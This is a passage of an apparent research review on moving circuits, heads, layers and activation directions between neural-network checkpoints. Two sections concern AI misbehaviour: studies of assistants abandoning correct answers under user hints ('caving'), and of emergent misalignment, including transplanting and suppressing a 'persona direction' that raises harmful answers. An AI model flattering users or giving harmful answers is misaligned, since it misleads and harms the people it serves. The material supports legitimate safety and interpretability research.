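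One set of models was trained on extra combined questions in which the held-out facts appeared only in second place. Their accuracy rose late, as in ordinary grokking, but they did not find the linking person on the way to the answer. After fine-tuning, they had memorised the new facts but could not combine them with old ones. A donor chosen only for its late jump in accuracy might therefore lack the circuit that the experimenter wants to transplant.

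## Moving parts between checkpoints without further training

If a recipient model trains after a transplant, its behaviour reflects both the transplanted part and what the recipient has learned since. Some experiments avoid this by copying a part from one checkpoint of a model into another and testing the hybrid immediately. The two checkpoints share their starting weights and some of their training, so they are more likely than separately trained models to store information in the same directions.

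### A model that gets worse before it gets better

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested Pythia models on the name task from Tigges and colleagues' study, where "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". The researchers measured

score difference = score of the correct name − score of the repeated name

and counted an answer as correct if the difference was positive, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

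Early in training, the models do worse than guessing. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, the 160-million-weight model scored the correct name higher on only 31.7 per cent of prompts. Its average score difference was −0.75, which makes the repeated name about twice as likely as the correct one. The 410-million and 1-billion-weight models fell as low as 29.3 and 36.3 per cent. Meanwhile, the 160-million-weight model's loss on ordinary text fell without interruption, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. Nine more runs of this model, each with a different seed, text order or starting weights, showed the same dip in accuracy.

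Dahiya and Blondin trace the dip partly to a group of copying heads, which raise the score of a name that appeared earlier. They used one set of prompts to select 21 of the 144 heads in the 160-million-weight model. On another set, they replaced each selected head's output at the end of the sentence with its average output on prompts where no name repeats. This raised the score difference by 0.80, and the same procedure raised it by 0.29 and 0.38 in the two larger models.

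A second test examined whether these heads copy names. The researchers kept the sentence the same but replaced the values that the heads read at the first "John" with values from a prompt that had a different name in that position. In the 160-million-weight model, the repeated name's score fell by 2.0 and the substituted name's score rose by 2.3. The heads therefore promote whichever name they read.

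The finished model also has a suppressing head, which lowers the score of the repeated name. From the end of the sentence, this head puts 93 per cent of its attention on the second "John". When accuracy was lowest, it put less than 1 per cent there, rising to 85 per cent a thousand steps later as accuracy began to recover. Dahiya and Blondin conclude that the dip is a temporary imbalance, in which copying already does harm while suppression has barely begun.

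### Inserting an output or inserting weights

If that account is right, the early model should improve when given the finished suppressing head. Dahiya and Blondin supplied the head in two ways, which test different things.

**Inserted output.** The researchers run the finished model on a prompt, record the suppressing head's output vector, and substitute it for the early head's output on the same prompt. Because the finished model has already found the repeated name, this tests whether the rest of the early model can use the result.

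**Inserted weights.** The researchers copy the finished head's query, key, value and output matrices into the early model, along with its own bias terms (constants that it adds). The head then computes a new output from the early model's residual stream. For this to succeed, the early model's representations must contain the information the head needs in a form it can use, and the early model must be able to use the head's output.

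In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a component's output can look important only because it collects or amplifies a signal from earlier layers. Moving the component's weights from one model to the other while keeping its input fixed tests whether its own training contributed to the difference between the two models.

The table shows the results of Dahiya and Blondin's inserting the weights at each model's low point. The recovery share is the fraction of the gap between the early checkpoint (the baseline) and the finished model (the donor) that the insertion closed. For the smallest model, it is (0.849 + 0.753) / (3.790 + 0.753) = 35 per cent.

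| Model size | Score difference, early model | With the finished head's weights | Finished model | Recovery share | Accuracy with the inserted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | −0.75 | 0.85 | 3.79 | 35% | 69% |
| 410 million | −0.70 | 1.88 | 3.09 | 68% | 89% |
| 1 billion | −0.54 | 0.98 | 3.23 | 41% | 81% |

One head was enough to turn a preference for the wrong name into a preference for the right one at all three sizes.

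Inserting the head's output also helped, but only about a third as much as inserting its weights. It raised the score difference by 0.58 in the 160-million-weight model and 0.75 in the 410-million-weight model, compared with 1.60 and 2.58 for the weights. This is surprising, because inserted weights have more ways to fail. They may work better because they compute the head's output from the early model's own representation of the name. An inserted output comes from the finished model's representation, and the early model's later layers may be less able to use it.

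### What limits the recovery

The early head might already have been computing the right thing but with too weak an output, in which case the transplant would only have strengthened that output. Dahiya and Blondin tested this by multiplying the early head's output by up to 16. Accuracy in the 160-million-weight model rose only from 31.7 to 36.3 per cent, so training must have changed what the head computes.

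To test whether finished weights help regardless of which head they come from, the researchers also copied eight randomly chosen heads from the finished model. These recovered between −5 and 11 per cent. As a control for the inserted output, they used a head whose output was about as large as the suppressing head's. Inserting that output changed the score difference by 0.01 in the 160-million-weight model and −0.35 in the 410-million-weight model.

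The eight-head control is less neutral than it seems, because the researchers excluded the 20 heads that most strongly promote the correct name. It shows that finished weights do not help automatically, but it does not show how the suppressing head compares with a typical head in the finished model. In the 410-million-weight model, transplanting eight heads that promote the correct name along with the suppressing head raised the recovery share from 68 to 88 per cent, so other heads accounted for much of what the single head failed to recover.

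Poor inputs may explain some of the rest. In the finished models, the suppressing head depends on information from the first MLP. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced that MLP's output with its output for a prompt without a repeated name, the head's attention to the second mention fell from 93 to 68 per cent in the smallest model. Almost none of this influence reached the head directly, so components in between must carry it, and these may not have developed yet at the low point. Measuring where the transplanted head attends inside the early model would show how much this matters.

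Removing the head from the finished model gives a second estimate of its importance, which differs from the first. The table shows both as shares of the total improvement between the low point and the end of training.

| Model size | Recovered by inserting the head's weights early | Lost by removing the head at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 35% | 59% |
| 410 million | 68% | 46% |
| 1 billion | 41% | 42% |

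In the 410-million-weight model, the head adds more to the early checkpoint than the finished model loses without it, probably because other heads in the finished model do some of the same work. In the smallest model, the head adds less than the finished model loses, as one would expect if the head needs support that the early checkpoint lacks. Because the head's contribution depends on the network around it, a recovery share of 68 per cent does not mean that the head does 68 per cent of the task.

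### Layers that had to change but do not transfer

Larger parts can be harder to move, even when they were essential during training. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (Touchent and de la Clergerie, 2026) reports an example in encoders, which read a whole text at once and turn it into vectors for tasks such as classification. Encoders usually learn by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. The researchers adapted a 22-layer French encoder to medical text by training it to predict the next token for 10 billion tokens, then hidden words again for 1 billion.

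This detour raised the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy out of 100 that penalises both false alarms and misses, from 58.9 to 61.6. Touchent and de la Clergerie compared the finished networks and found that the detour had changed the lowest eight layers at least five times as much as a change of random seed would. To test how important those layers were, they froze groups of layers during the next-token phase and, in a separate experiment, copied groups of layers from the finished detour model into the finished ordinary model.

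| Layers | Frozen during the detour: F1, eight tasks | Copied afterwards: F1, one task |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0–7) | 59.3 | 31.9 |
| Middle (8–14) | 61.2 | 35.3 |
| Late (15–21) | – | 32.4 |
| For comparison: ordinary model | 58.9 | 32.8 |
| For comparison: detour model | 61.6 | 39.9 |

Freezing the low layers removed most of the benefit, so most of it depended on these layers changing during the detour. But copying the changed layers into the ordinary model recovered none of the benefit, and the resulting model did slightly worse than either original.

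Both results can hold because the two designs put the low layers next to different upper layers. During the detour, the upper layers trained along with the changing low layers and could adjust to them. The ordinary model's upper layers had adjusted to different low layers, and the model had no further training after the copy. Touchent and de la Clergerie attribute the failure to this mismatch, the same loss of co-adaptation that Yosinski and colleagues had found in image networks. On this reading, the changes in the low layers were necessary for the benefit, but part of the benefit comes from how the upper layers learned to use them.

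The middle layers show the opposite pattern. Freezing them did almost no harm, yet copying them recovered 35 per cent of the gap, the most of any group. Perhaps the late layers can compensate when the middle layers are frozen, whereas the lowest layers have no earlier ones to compensate for them. Someone who saw only the copying results would have picked the wrong layers as the source of the improvement.

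The two columns are not directly comparable, though. The freezing scores come from encoders that trained further on each task, with nine seeds. For the copying scores, the researchers kept the hybrid fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its vectors, for one task and with three seeds. The 0.9-point drop below the ordinary model could be chance, but the failure to recover any of a 7.1-point gap is less likely to be. Training the hybrid briefly, or adding a stitching layer above the copied layers, would show whether the copied layers contain useful information that the upper layers cannot use.

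*Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) measures such dependence in language models. It runs a further-trained model's late layers after that model's own earlier layers and after the original model's, then compares the effects. If the late layers worked equally well in both cases, they would not depend on what further training had changed in the earlier layers.

### A bias circuit before and after post-training

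Copying can also test whether a later training stage built a circuit or only changed how the model uses one it already had. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) asked this about post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained text predictor into an assistant. Assistants often abandon a correct answer to a multiple-choice question when the user adds a hint such as "I think the answer is B". The researchers call this caving.

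A few heads account for much of the hint's effect on the answers. In three assistants, Gupta and colleagues reset eight heads to their outputs without the hint. This reversed 69 to 92 per cent of the switched answers, while resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8 per cent.

If post-training had created the tendency to cave by changing these heads, restoring their pretrained weights should reduce caving. The researchers copied the query and output weights of six heads from the pretrained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model into Tulu 3, an assistant built from it. The caving rate was 80 per cent before the copy and 81 to 82 per cent after it.

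A transplant that changes nothing is informative only if the method can produce an effect, so Gupta and colleagues also copied the assistant's first 12 layers into the pretrained model, which raised caving from 21 to 90 per cent. However, this control replaced far more weights than the six-head transplant. Without a hint, the share of questions the pretrained model answered correctly also rose, from 3 to 72 per cent, so much of the control's effect may have come from making the model answer in the assistant's chat format at all.

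After the copy, the six heads still took their input from the assistant's residual stream. Post-training could have changed the information that reaches them, and copying their weights would not undo that. Gupta and colleagues therefore conclude only that the difference in caving does not lie in these weights. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern for instruction following, where the new ability probably came from early layers, while heads in the middle layers collected the signal and passed it on.

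Fine-tuning provides further evidence that the circuit already existed. After fine-tuning on only about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with hints, the pretrained Llama caved in chat format as often as the full assistant. Resetting the eight heads reversed 54 to 73 per cent of these new errors.

### Swapping attention under rules set in advance

Gupta and colleagues then examined the last stage of post-training, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. They compared checkpoints before and after this stage in Tulu 3 and in OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion weights. They measured susceptibility, the amount by which a hint raises the probability of the wrong option it names, and found that it usually rose during this stage.

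In six middle layers, the researchers replaced each checkpoint's attention patterns with those the other checkpoint computed for the same prompt. This moved susceptibility 61 to 73 per cent of the way to the other checkpoint's level, in both directions and in both models. A swap that merely disturbed the network would be unlikely to raise susceptibility in one checkpoint and lower it in the other by similar shares. But the absolute differences between checkpoints are small. In a related test with the same kind of hint, they were about 0.06 in both models, so modest errors could change the percentages considerably.

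One of the rules Gupta and colleagues had set for success required the six layers to move susceptibility more than twice as far as the strongest control set of layers. Tulu failed this rule because some random sets moved susceptibility by 63 to 74 per cent. Those sets included layer 17, which contains an important head of the bias circuit. For each model, they then drew 20 new sets that excluded the circuit's layers, and all of them moved susceptibility by less than 30 per cent.

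The second result supports the claim that the effect is specific to the circuit's region, but the researchers had already noticed the role of layer 17 on the same questions. Readers can see this because of the original rule, without which the study could have left out the failed control. The researchers list 13 rules that their results did not meet, and acknowledge that the log of these rules has no external timestamps, so outsiders cannot confirm when the rules were written.

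An attention pattern depends on everything the model computed in earlier layers, so the swap shows where the effect of reinforcement learning passes through the network, but not which weights that training changed. In this respect, the swap is more like Dahiya and Blondin's inserted output than their inserted weights.

Hybrids can also behave unlike either source model. *Represented but misread* (2026) swapped internal states between pretrained and fine-tuned versions of Apertus, an open language model. On the study's measure, the pretrained version scored 0.43 and the fine-tuned one −0.04. Inserting the fine-tuned model's layer-12 states at the positions after a text lowered the pretrained model's score to −0.48. This would count as 194 per cent recovery, although the hybrid overshot the fine-tuned model's score instead of reproducing it.

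*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) controls for the disruption caused by moving states between checkpoints. It first measures this disruption by inserting the other checkpoint's states for the same input. It then inserts states for a changed input and counts only the additional effect.

### Did the missing part cause the delay?

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, treat a successful transplant into an early checkpoint as an explanation of why the behaviour came late. They studied Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million weights, using ten training runs of each size. For a given prompt, they found the first checkpoint that predicted the right next token. They then inserted that checkpoint's attention patterns into the one just before it, in the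 16 heads where this helped most.

The earlier checkpoint now solved the task, including a version of the Mary and John problem. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that learning attention patterns is the "bottleneck" for such abilities.

The result shows that the earlier checkpoint could already do the rest of the computation once it had the patterns. But the researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, which makes a large recovery more likely. The two checkpoints were also usually only 1,000 steps apart, so the result describes the model shortly before it succeeded. It does not show how much earlier the patterns would have been useful, or why they took so long to form. They might have depended on another part of the model, or on enough training examples of the right kind.

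Testing whether something is a bottleneck in learning requires training, because the claim is about how fast the network learns. Baherwani and colleagues ran such a test on an artificial task in which each output bit depends on three of 16 input bits. When they pushed attention towards the right bits throughout training, the network learned almost immediately. This is much better evidence of a bottleneck than a transplant without further training, but it comes from the artificial task, not the Pythia models.

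Dahiya and Blondin's transplant likewise does not explain the dip. Adding a suppressing head improved the model's answers at step 2,000, but so did replacing the copying heads' outputs. Because at least two changes help, the transplant's success does not show that the lack of a suppressing head caused the dip. Neither change explains why the suppressing head formed when it did, a question Dahiya and Blondin leave open. Suppression may become useful only once the model copies names, or the training text may determine the order in which the heads form.

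There is some evidence that the training text affects whether accuracy dips during training. Researchers trained small transformers on ordinary text, with a fixed share of the sequences replaced by examples of the name task. When that share was 5 or 15 per cent, accuracy on unfamiliar names fell below chance and later recovered to about 90 per cent. At 30 per cent, it never fell below its starting value. Changing how often the task appears can therefore remove the dip without any transplant, although this experiment tracked only accuracy, not the attention heads responsible for it.

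A model may use different parts early in an ordinary training run than it does once training is finished. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) identified induction heads separately at each checkpoint of models with about a billion weights. The set of heads present when the circuit formed had an overlap of only about a third with the final set. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found a similar change in the 1-billion-weight Pythia model, where information about whether a subject is singular or plural first travels mainly through a head in layer 15 and later through one in layer 13. Moving the layer-13 head into an earlier checkpoint could give the model a working route that it would not have used at that stage.

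Dahiya and Blondin suggest intervening during training to change how copying develops, then measuring the effect on suppression. If suppression depends on copying, holding back the copying heads should delay suppression. If suppression still forms at the usual time, the order in which the two form in an ordinary run does not reflect a dependence between them.

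## Installing a chosen behaviour

Dahiya and Blondin's transplanted head changed which name an early checkpoint preferred, without any training. Someone who wants to give a network a particular behaviour on purpose has to show more than an immediate change in a score. Four tests are useful here:

- **The behaviour appears on insertion.** The recipient shows it before any further training, and more strongly than after a control insertion of similar size. Shinnick and colleagues did not apply this test to their hybrid of two donors, because they trained it on each task before measuring it.
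- **The behaviour survives further training.** Later training may overwrite a part that it does not reward.
- **The network uses the part for its original function.** Trained weights can also help merely as a convenient starting point. If the function matters, disabling it should remove the benefit.
- **Other abilities are unharmed.** The recipient does everything else as well as before.

The hand-built induction circuit matched repeated tokens before any training. Fittschen and colleagues found that later training kept the induction heads in the same places. The circuit's advantage fades as ordinary networks form their own induction circuits. The network that received the circuit had random weights, so it had no other abilities to lose.

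### A small network inside a larger one

One experimenter tested whether a transplanted circuit survives training, using transformers that play Domineering, a game in which one player places dominoes vertically on a board and the other horizontally. The experimenter divided a 16 × 16 board into 16 square sectors and trained a small network to evaluate positions, choose moves, and predict the number of legal vertical moves minus the number of legal horizontal moves in each sector. The experimenter then copied this network into the first three layers of a larger, randomly initialised network and trained the larger network on the game but not on the sector predictions.

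The larger network has extra heads and neurons in those three layers. With random weights, they would add noise to the residual stream and disrupt the copied computation. The experimenter therefore set their output weights to zero but left their input weights random. A neuron adds

w_out × f(w_in · x)

to the residual stream, where x is its input and f a nonlinear function. If w_out is zero, it adds nothing, whatever its input. The copied heads and neurons therefore receive exactly the inputs they received in the small network.

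The new neurons can still learn. Suppose a neuron's activation, f(w_in · x), is 0.8, and the loss falls by 0.5 for each unit added to the neuron's output. With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step moves the output weight from 0 to 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04. The input weights don't move in the first step, because changing them has no effect while the output weight is zero, but they can move after that. If the input weights also started at zero, the activation would usually be zero, and the neuron would never start to learn.

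The larger networks with an embedded small network learned faster than an ordinary random one, unsurprisingly, since the small network had already trained on the game. To find out what happened to the sector counts, the experimenter fitted a linear probe (a regression that predicts a quantity from a network's activations) after the third layer. At the end of training, the probe explained about 33 per cent of the variation in the counts, compared with 28 per cent in the ordinary network. When the embedded network had never learned the counts, the probe did worse than in the ordinary network, so embedding just any trained network does not produce the small advantage.

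But the small network had learned to make the counts easy to read, so training seems to have overwritten most of what the small network supplied. The difference was still shrinking when training stopped. One curve fitted to the decline levels off above zero, while another is compatible with the difference disappearing. The experimenter did not test whether the larger network used what remained. Removing the sector information from the activations and measuring how well the network then plays would show this.

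The result may differ from that of the induction circuit because the recipient networks were trained on different tasks. Ordinary text contains many repeated sequences, so language-model training rewards an induction head at every stage. Sector counts are at best an intermediate step towards choosing a move, and the larger network may have found more useful steps.

In *LM²*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) avoid overwriting by keeping the two networks separate. They trained a small story generator that writes one character at a time, then compiled it into 40 new layers placed before the 24 layers of a chat model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The chat model's layers add nothing to the residual stream while the merged model writes a story, and the new layers add nothing on ordinary text. In the tested runs, the merged model wrote exactly the same characters as the standalone generator, and the chat model's computation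 was unchanged apart from rounding.

The story generator therefore works as soon as it is inserted and keeps its original function. But the chat model only determines whether the generator runs and does not build on its computation. Chawla and Dhiman also did not train the merged model further, so the experiment does not show whether further training would preserve the separation.

### Copying modules between language models

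Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Learning*, copied single weight matrices between existing language models with no training afterwards. Each matrix came from an attention layer or MLP and replaced the matrix with the same name and shape in the recipient.

To choose the modules, the researchers gave both models the same mathematics problems. After each generated token, they recorded the average size of every module's output,

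a = (|h₁| + |h₂| + … + |h_d|) / d

where h₁ to h_d are the d numbers in the output. A module's score is the average difference in a between donor and recipient. They copied the K modules with the highest scores, trying values of K from 8 to 128.

This score compares only the size of the outputs. A donor module that produces (3, −1) and a recipient module that produces (−1, 3) both have an average size of 2, so their score is zero even though they write different information. A high score also doesn't prove that a module is relevant to mathematics, since the outputs can differ in size for unrelated reasons.

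Yoon and colleagues tested two pairs of models: Phi-3-mini with its successor Phi-3.5-mini, and Gemma 2 (2 billion weights) with its instruction-tuned version. They used 50 problems and five limits on answer length. The donor at each limit was whichever model did better. They calculated the recovery share on accuracy, with the unmodified recipient as the baseline. This share is undefined where the two models start with the same accuracy.

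The table converts their accuracies into correct answers out of 50, using the best K for each limit.

| Models | Token limit | Recipient before | Donor | Recipient after | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | 32 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 300% |
| Phi | 64 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Phi | 128 | 8 | 15 | 13 | 71% |
| Phi | 256 | 17 | 17 | 18 | undefined |
| Phi | 512 | 18 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Gemma | 32 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
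| Gemma | 64 | 4 | 4 | 4 | undefined |
| Gemma | 128 | 3 | 11 | 5 | 25% |
| Gemma | 256 | 3 | 18 | 6 | 20% |
| Gemma | 512 | 3 | 15 | 7 | 33% |

A recovery above 100 per cent means that the recipient ended up better than the donor. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the copied modules and the rest of the recipient performed better together than either original model did. But the 300 per cent figure comes from three additional correct answers. The donor had answered only one more question correctly than the original recipient, so each additional correct answer counted as 100 per cent.

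Recovery reached 100 per cent only where the donor led by one or two questions, and was between 20 and 71 per cent where it led by seven or more. The researchers also chose the best of five values of K on the same questions they used to report the result, which favours lucky outcomes. They did not copy randomly chosen modules as a control.

The 128-token Phi result, with five additional correct answers, is better evidence that something useful was transferred, but it may not have been mathematical ability. The models had to put their final answer in a box, and short token limits favour a model that does so quickly. Counting how many answers contained a box would help to distinguish these explanations. Yoon and colleagues did not test other abilities, so their statement that the recipient keeps most of its original characteristics is an assumption. They also did not train the recipient further,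 so the experiment does not show whether the transplanted behaviour would survive later training.

### Transplanting a misalignment persona

Emergent misalignment occurs when a language model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) studied this in Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. They fine-tuned its pretrained (base) and assistant (instruct) versions on 6,000 code samples with security flaws. They mainly used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

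They then looked for a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to the harmful behaviour:

persona direction = average activation on misaligned answers − average activation on aligned answers

They took the direction from one fine-tuned version and added it to the late layers of another version as it generated answers. The two models shared only their pretraining. They added the fine-tuned instruct model's direction to the base model, and the fine-tuned base model's direction to an instruct model fine-tuned on secure code. As controls, they added random directions of the same size. Another language model judged whether each answer was both coherent and misaligned.

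With directions from three fine-tuning seeds, an average of 2.83 per cent of answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1 per cent for random directions. The table shows more detailed tests, including one on 20 questions that were not used to find the direction. The last three rows use a second direction, which Drake and Eberstadt obtained without harmful fine-tuning by telling the ordinary instruct model to behave in an evil or ethical way.

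| Source of direction | Recipient | Questions | Persona direction | Random direction | Nothing added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Base | Original 8 | 3.55% | 0.90% | 0.55% |
| Insecure code | Base | Held-out 20 | 6.3% | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| Insecure code | Instruct, fine-tuned on secure code | Original 8 | 3.35% | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| Insecure code | Ordinary instruct | Original 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
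| Evil and ethical prompts | Base | Original 8 | 3.88% | 0.88% | 0.25% |
| Evil and ethical prompts | Base | Held-out 20 | 7.50% | 2.62% | 3.75% |
| Evil and ethical prompts | Ordinary instruct | Original 8 | 11.50% | 0% | 0% |

Inserting the direction produces the behaviour, but only weakly. On the held-out questions, more than half of the 6.3 per cent was present without adding a direction. The increase over a random direction is still unlikely to be chance (p = 0.005), and it appeared on all eight of the original questions. A sentiment direction, unrelated to misalignment, did not have this effect. The average of 2.83 per cent excludes a fourth seed, whose fine-tuned model produced too few misaligned answers to calculate a direction, so it covers only transplants from donors in which fine-tuning had already produced the behaviour.

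Drake and Eberstadt tested whether a model uses its own persona direction by removing that direction from the activations of a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. This reduced the model's rate of misaligned answers from 21 to 10 per cent, while removing a random direction had no such effect. About half of the misaligned behaviour therefore depends on the persona direction.

The added direction changes no weights, so it cannot persist on its own. To test whether training would make it permanent, the researchers added it throughout fine-tuning on insecure code and then removed it. They updated all the weights, a method that by itself produced almost no emergent misalignment from insecure code. Afterwards, 0.50 per cent of answers were misaligned, the same as without the added direction. Perhaps training did not build the shift into the weights because the researchers were already supplying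 it.

### Preventing the persona

The persona direction was more useful for prevention. During LoRA fine-tuning on insecure code, Drake and Eberstadt removed it from the late layers at every step, then tested the model without removing it.

| Fine-tuning on insecure code | Misaligned answers, three seeds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.75%, 5.12%, 5.50% |
| Random direction removed | 4.38%, 4.50%, 6.00% |
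| Persona direction removed | 1.62%, 0.75%, 1.12% |
| Code described as a security exercise | 0%, 0%, 0% |

Removing the direction prevented most of the misalignment, and the model still learned to write insecure code about as often as it did with a random direction removed. The last row shows inoculation, which requires no knowledge of the model's internals. The researchers added text to the training examples that presented the insecure code as a legitimate exercise. This prevented even more of the misalignment, but it also reduced the share of insecure code the model wrote from about 27 to 10 per cent.

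Their explanation is that LoRA has limited capacity, and strengthening the persona fits the insecure code while using little of it. If the persona is unavailable or no longer helps, the model learns the narrow task another way.

A related intervention, subtracting the persona direction during training, had the opposite effect. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights on bad medical advice, it raised the rate of misaligned answers from 19.2 to 28.4 per cent, while subtracting a random direction lowered the rate to 12.0 per cent. In the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, subtracting the persona direction raised the rate from 24.2 to 49.7 per cent. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the persona is part of how the model learns openly harmful advice, so training compensates for the subtraction by moving the model further along the persona direction.

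The two experiments differ in more than the type of harmful data. One used LoRA and the other updated all the weights, and their interventions also worked differently. Suppose an activation has a component of 3 along the persona direction. Removing the direction sets this component to zero, however large training makes it. Subtracting 4 gives −1, but training can restore the value of 3 by raising the component to 7, where it remains once the subtraction stops. Removing the direction during training on medical advice would show whether the harmful data or the form of intervention caused the reversal.

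### Why a direction is not a circuit

Adding a direction v with strength α changes every residual-stream vector x to

x + αv

The added vector is the same for every prompt and position. Writing it into a layer as a bias term would make it permanent, but it still would not compute anything from the input. An induction circuit makes "c" more likely after "a b c a b" and "z" more likely after "x y z x y". Adding a vector that makes "c" more likely would do so after both sequences, even though "z" should follow the second.

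A direction can therefore only change how strongly a recipient expresses something it can already do. The prompt-based direction came from an instruct model that had received no harmful fine-tuning, so that model could already produce such answers. The insecure-code direction had no effect on the same model at the same strength. Raising the strength to 1.5 times that level damaged the answers without installing the behaviour, as only 38 per cent were coherent and about 1 per cent were misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt did not otherwise test how the transplant affected the recipients' abilities.

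### What an installer must know

To install a circuit, someone first has to specify what it should compute. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) gave this job to an AI coding agent, which wrote new, untrained attention heads and neurons into two small language models. One module multiplies numbers of up to 20 digits, using 100 heads and 6,252 neurons in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The agent could try it only on numbers of up to 6 digits, yet the modules were 100 per cent accurate on the longer numbers in the final test. A LoRA trained with the same budget reached at most 2.1 per cent.

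Each module has a gate that is exactly zero unless the prompt has the right form. Combined modules for six reasoning tasks did not change the models' predictions on about a million tokens of Wikipedia text. Four of 45 modules tested separately had small side effects, and text that resembles the task can open a gate by mistake.

Rivadeneira Quintero did not train the models further. Training on unrelated text should barely change the new weights, because a closed gate blocks training updates to them. But it would still change the original layers around them, and the modules might then receive inputs they can no longer process correctly. Fine-tuning such a model on ordinary text and then testing its multiplication would be a simple way to check whether this happens.

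Installing a behaviour also requires knowing how the particular recipient network represents information. In *WeightCode*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs that inspect a trained network and calculate changes to its weights. One program made an image classifier resistant to visual noise by turning little-used neurons into gates. The main gate opened on 99.5 per cent of noisy image patches and 0.5 per cent of clean ones. When open, it subtracted the shift that noise causes. Disabling all the gates removed the whole benefit, which is strong evidence that they worked as intended.

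The researchers then tried moving ten such changes to five networks trained from other seeds. Copying the new weights had almost no benefit. Rerunning the program, so that it measured each recipient and calculated new weights, produced 83 to 110 per cent of the original gain. Copying did work between networks that had started from the same pretrained model, where it produced about 90 per cent of the gain from rerunning the program.

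Installing a new behaviour can also damage an earlier one by overwriting the neurons it uses. A program written for the original network overwrote the neurons of the noise gate while adding resistance to low contrast, because those neurons are idle on clean images and appeared to be unused. The network then failed on 1,224 of 4,000 noisy test images. Li and colleagues avoided this by having new programs written for the modified network and checked against its earlier abilities. Six such programs added resistance to low contrast and changed the resistance to noise by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

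The behaviours researchers have installed this way all have short, exact descriptions. They include continuing repeated sequences, doing arithmetic, evaluating logical expressions and tracking which person holds which object. Li and colleagues also changed 257 weights in a network so that it could use the command "jump" in new combinations. The network already knew how to combine "walk", "look" and "run" with other words, so the program mostly had to give "jump" an embedding similar to theirs.

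Rivadeneira Quintero's addition modules solved every test problem, but they can fail when a carry has to pass through several consecutive columns whose digits sum to 9. Neither general mathematical problem-solving nor misalignment has a description comparable to that of addition. Drake and Eberstadt identify a direction that makes harmful answers more likely, but not the heads and neurons that turn it into a particular answer.

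## Blocking a behaviour from being learned

Preventing a behaviour takes less knowledge than installing one. Drake and Eberstadt could not explain how a model computes a harmful answer, but they prevented most of the misalignment by removing one direction during fine-tuning. To block a behaviour, an experimenter needs a part that the network must use to learn it and a way to keep that part from developing.

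A block works only if every other route to the behaviour is too slow or too hard to learn in the training time available. Alternative routes are common. In Singh and colleagues' study, for example, each of the eight induction heads could learn the task when trained alone, but more slowly.

### A fast route and a slow one

A small example shows how much depends on when the experimenter stops. Suppose a network's output is p = u + 0.1v, where u and v are weights that start at zero, and training has to bring p to 1. With the loss ½(1 − p)², gradient flow gives

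du/dt = 1 − p and dv/dt = 0.1 × (1 − p)

Because u grows ten times as fast as v and has ten times the weight in the output, it supplies 99 per cent of the final output. If the experimenter holds u at zero, only the slow route through v remains, and dp/dt = 0.01 × (1 − p).

| Time units | Output with both routes | Output with u held at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
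| 100 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 230 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The block appears to work if training stops at 20 time units but to fail if it stops at 230. In both cases, u still accounts for nearly all of the behaviour in an ordinary run.

### Suppressing attention to grammar

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment of this kind on syntactic attention, in which some heads attend from a word to the words it is grammatically linked to, such as from "nests" to "ugly" in "builds ugly nests". The researchers trained BERT, a 12-layer encoder, and tested its grammar on pairs of sentences. The model should assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each pair, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

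In ordinary runs, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Syntactic attention appeared abruptly at the start of this fall, and the grammar score began to climb shortly afterwards. To find out whether the second change depended on the first, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

L = L_words + λ × Σ γ(x_i, x_j)

L_words is the ordinary loss, the sum runs over grammatically linked pairs of words, and γ is the largest attention weight between the two words in a pair. A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative λ promotes it. The results after 100,000 steps are averages over three seeds.

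| Syntactic attention | Loss | Grammar score | Language-understanding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 59% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 69% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 74% |

Suppression removed the sudden rise in grammatical ability, but in the final scores the suppressed models kept about 70 per cent of the ordinary models' margin over guessing (17 points out of 24). Chen and colleagues' conclusion that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical abilities is therefore too strong, and they acknowledge that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of these abilities. The penalty may also have done more than block grammar, because linked words often stand next to each other and so it discourages attention to nearby words in general. Penalising attention to unrelated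 words at the same distances would show how much of the damage comes from this broader effect.

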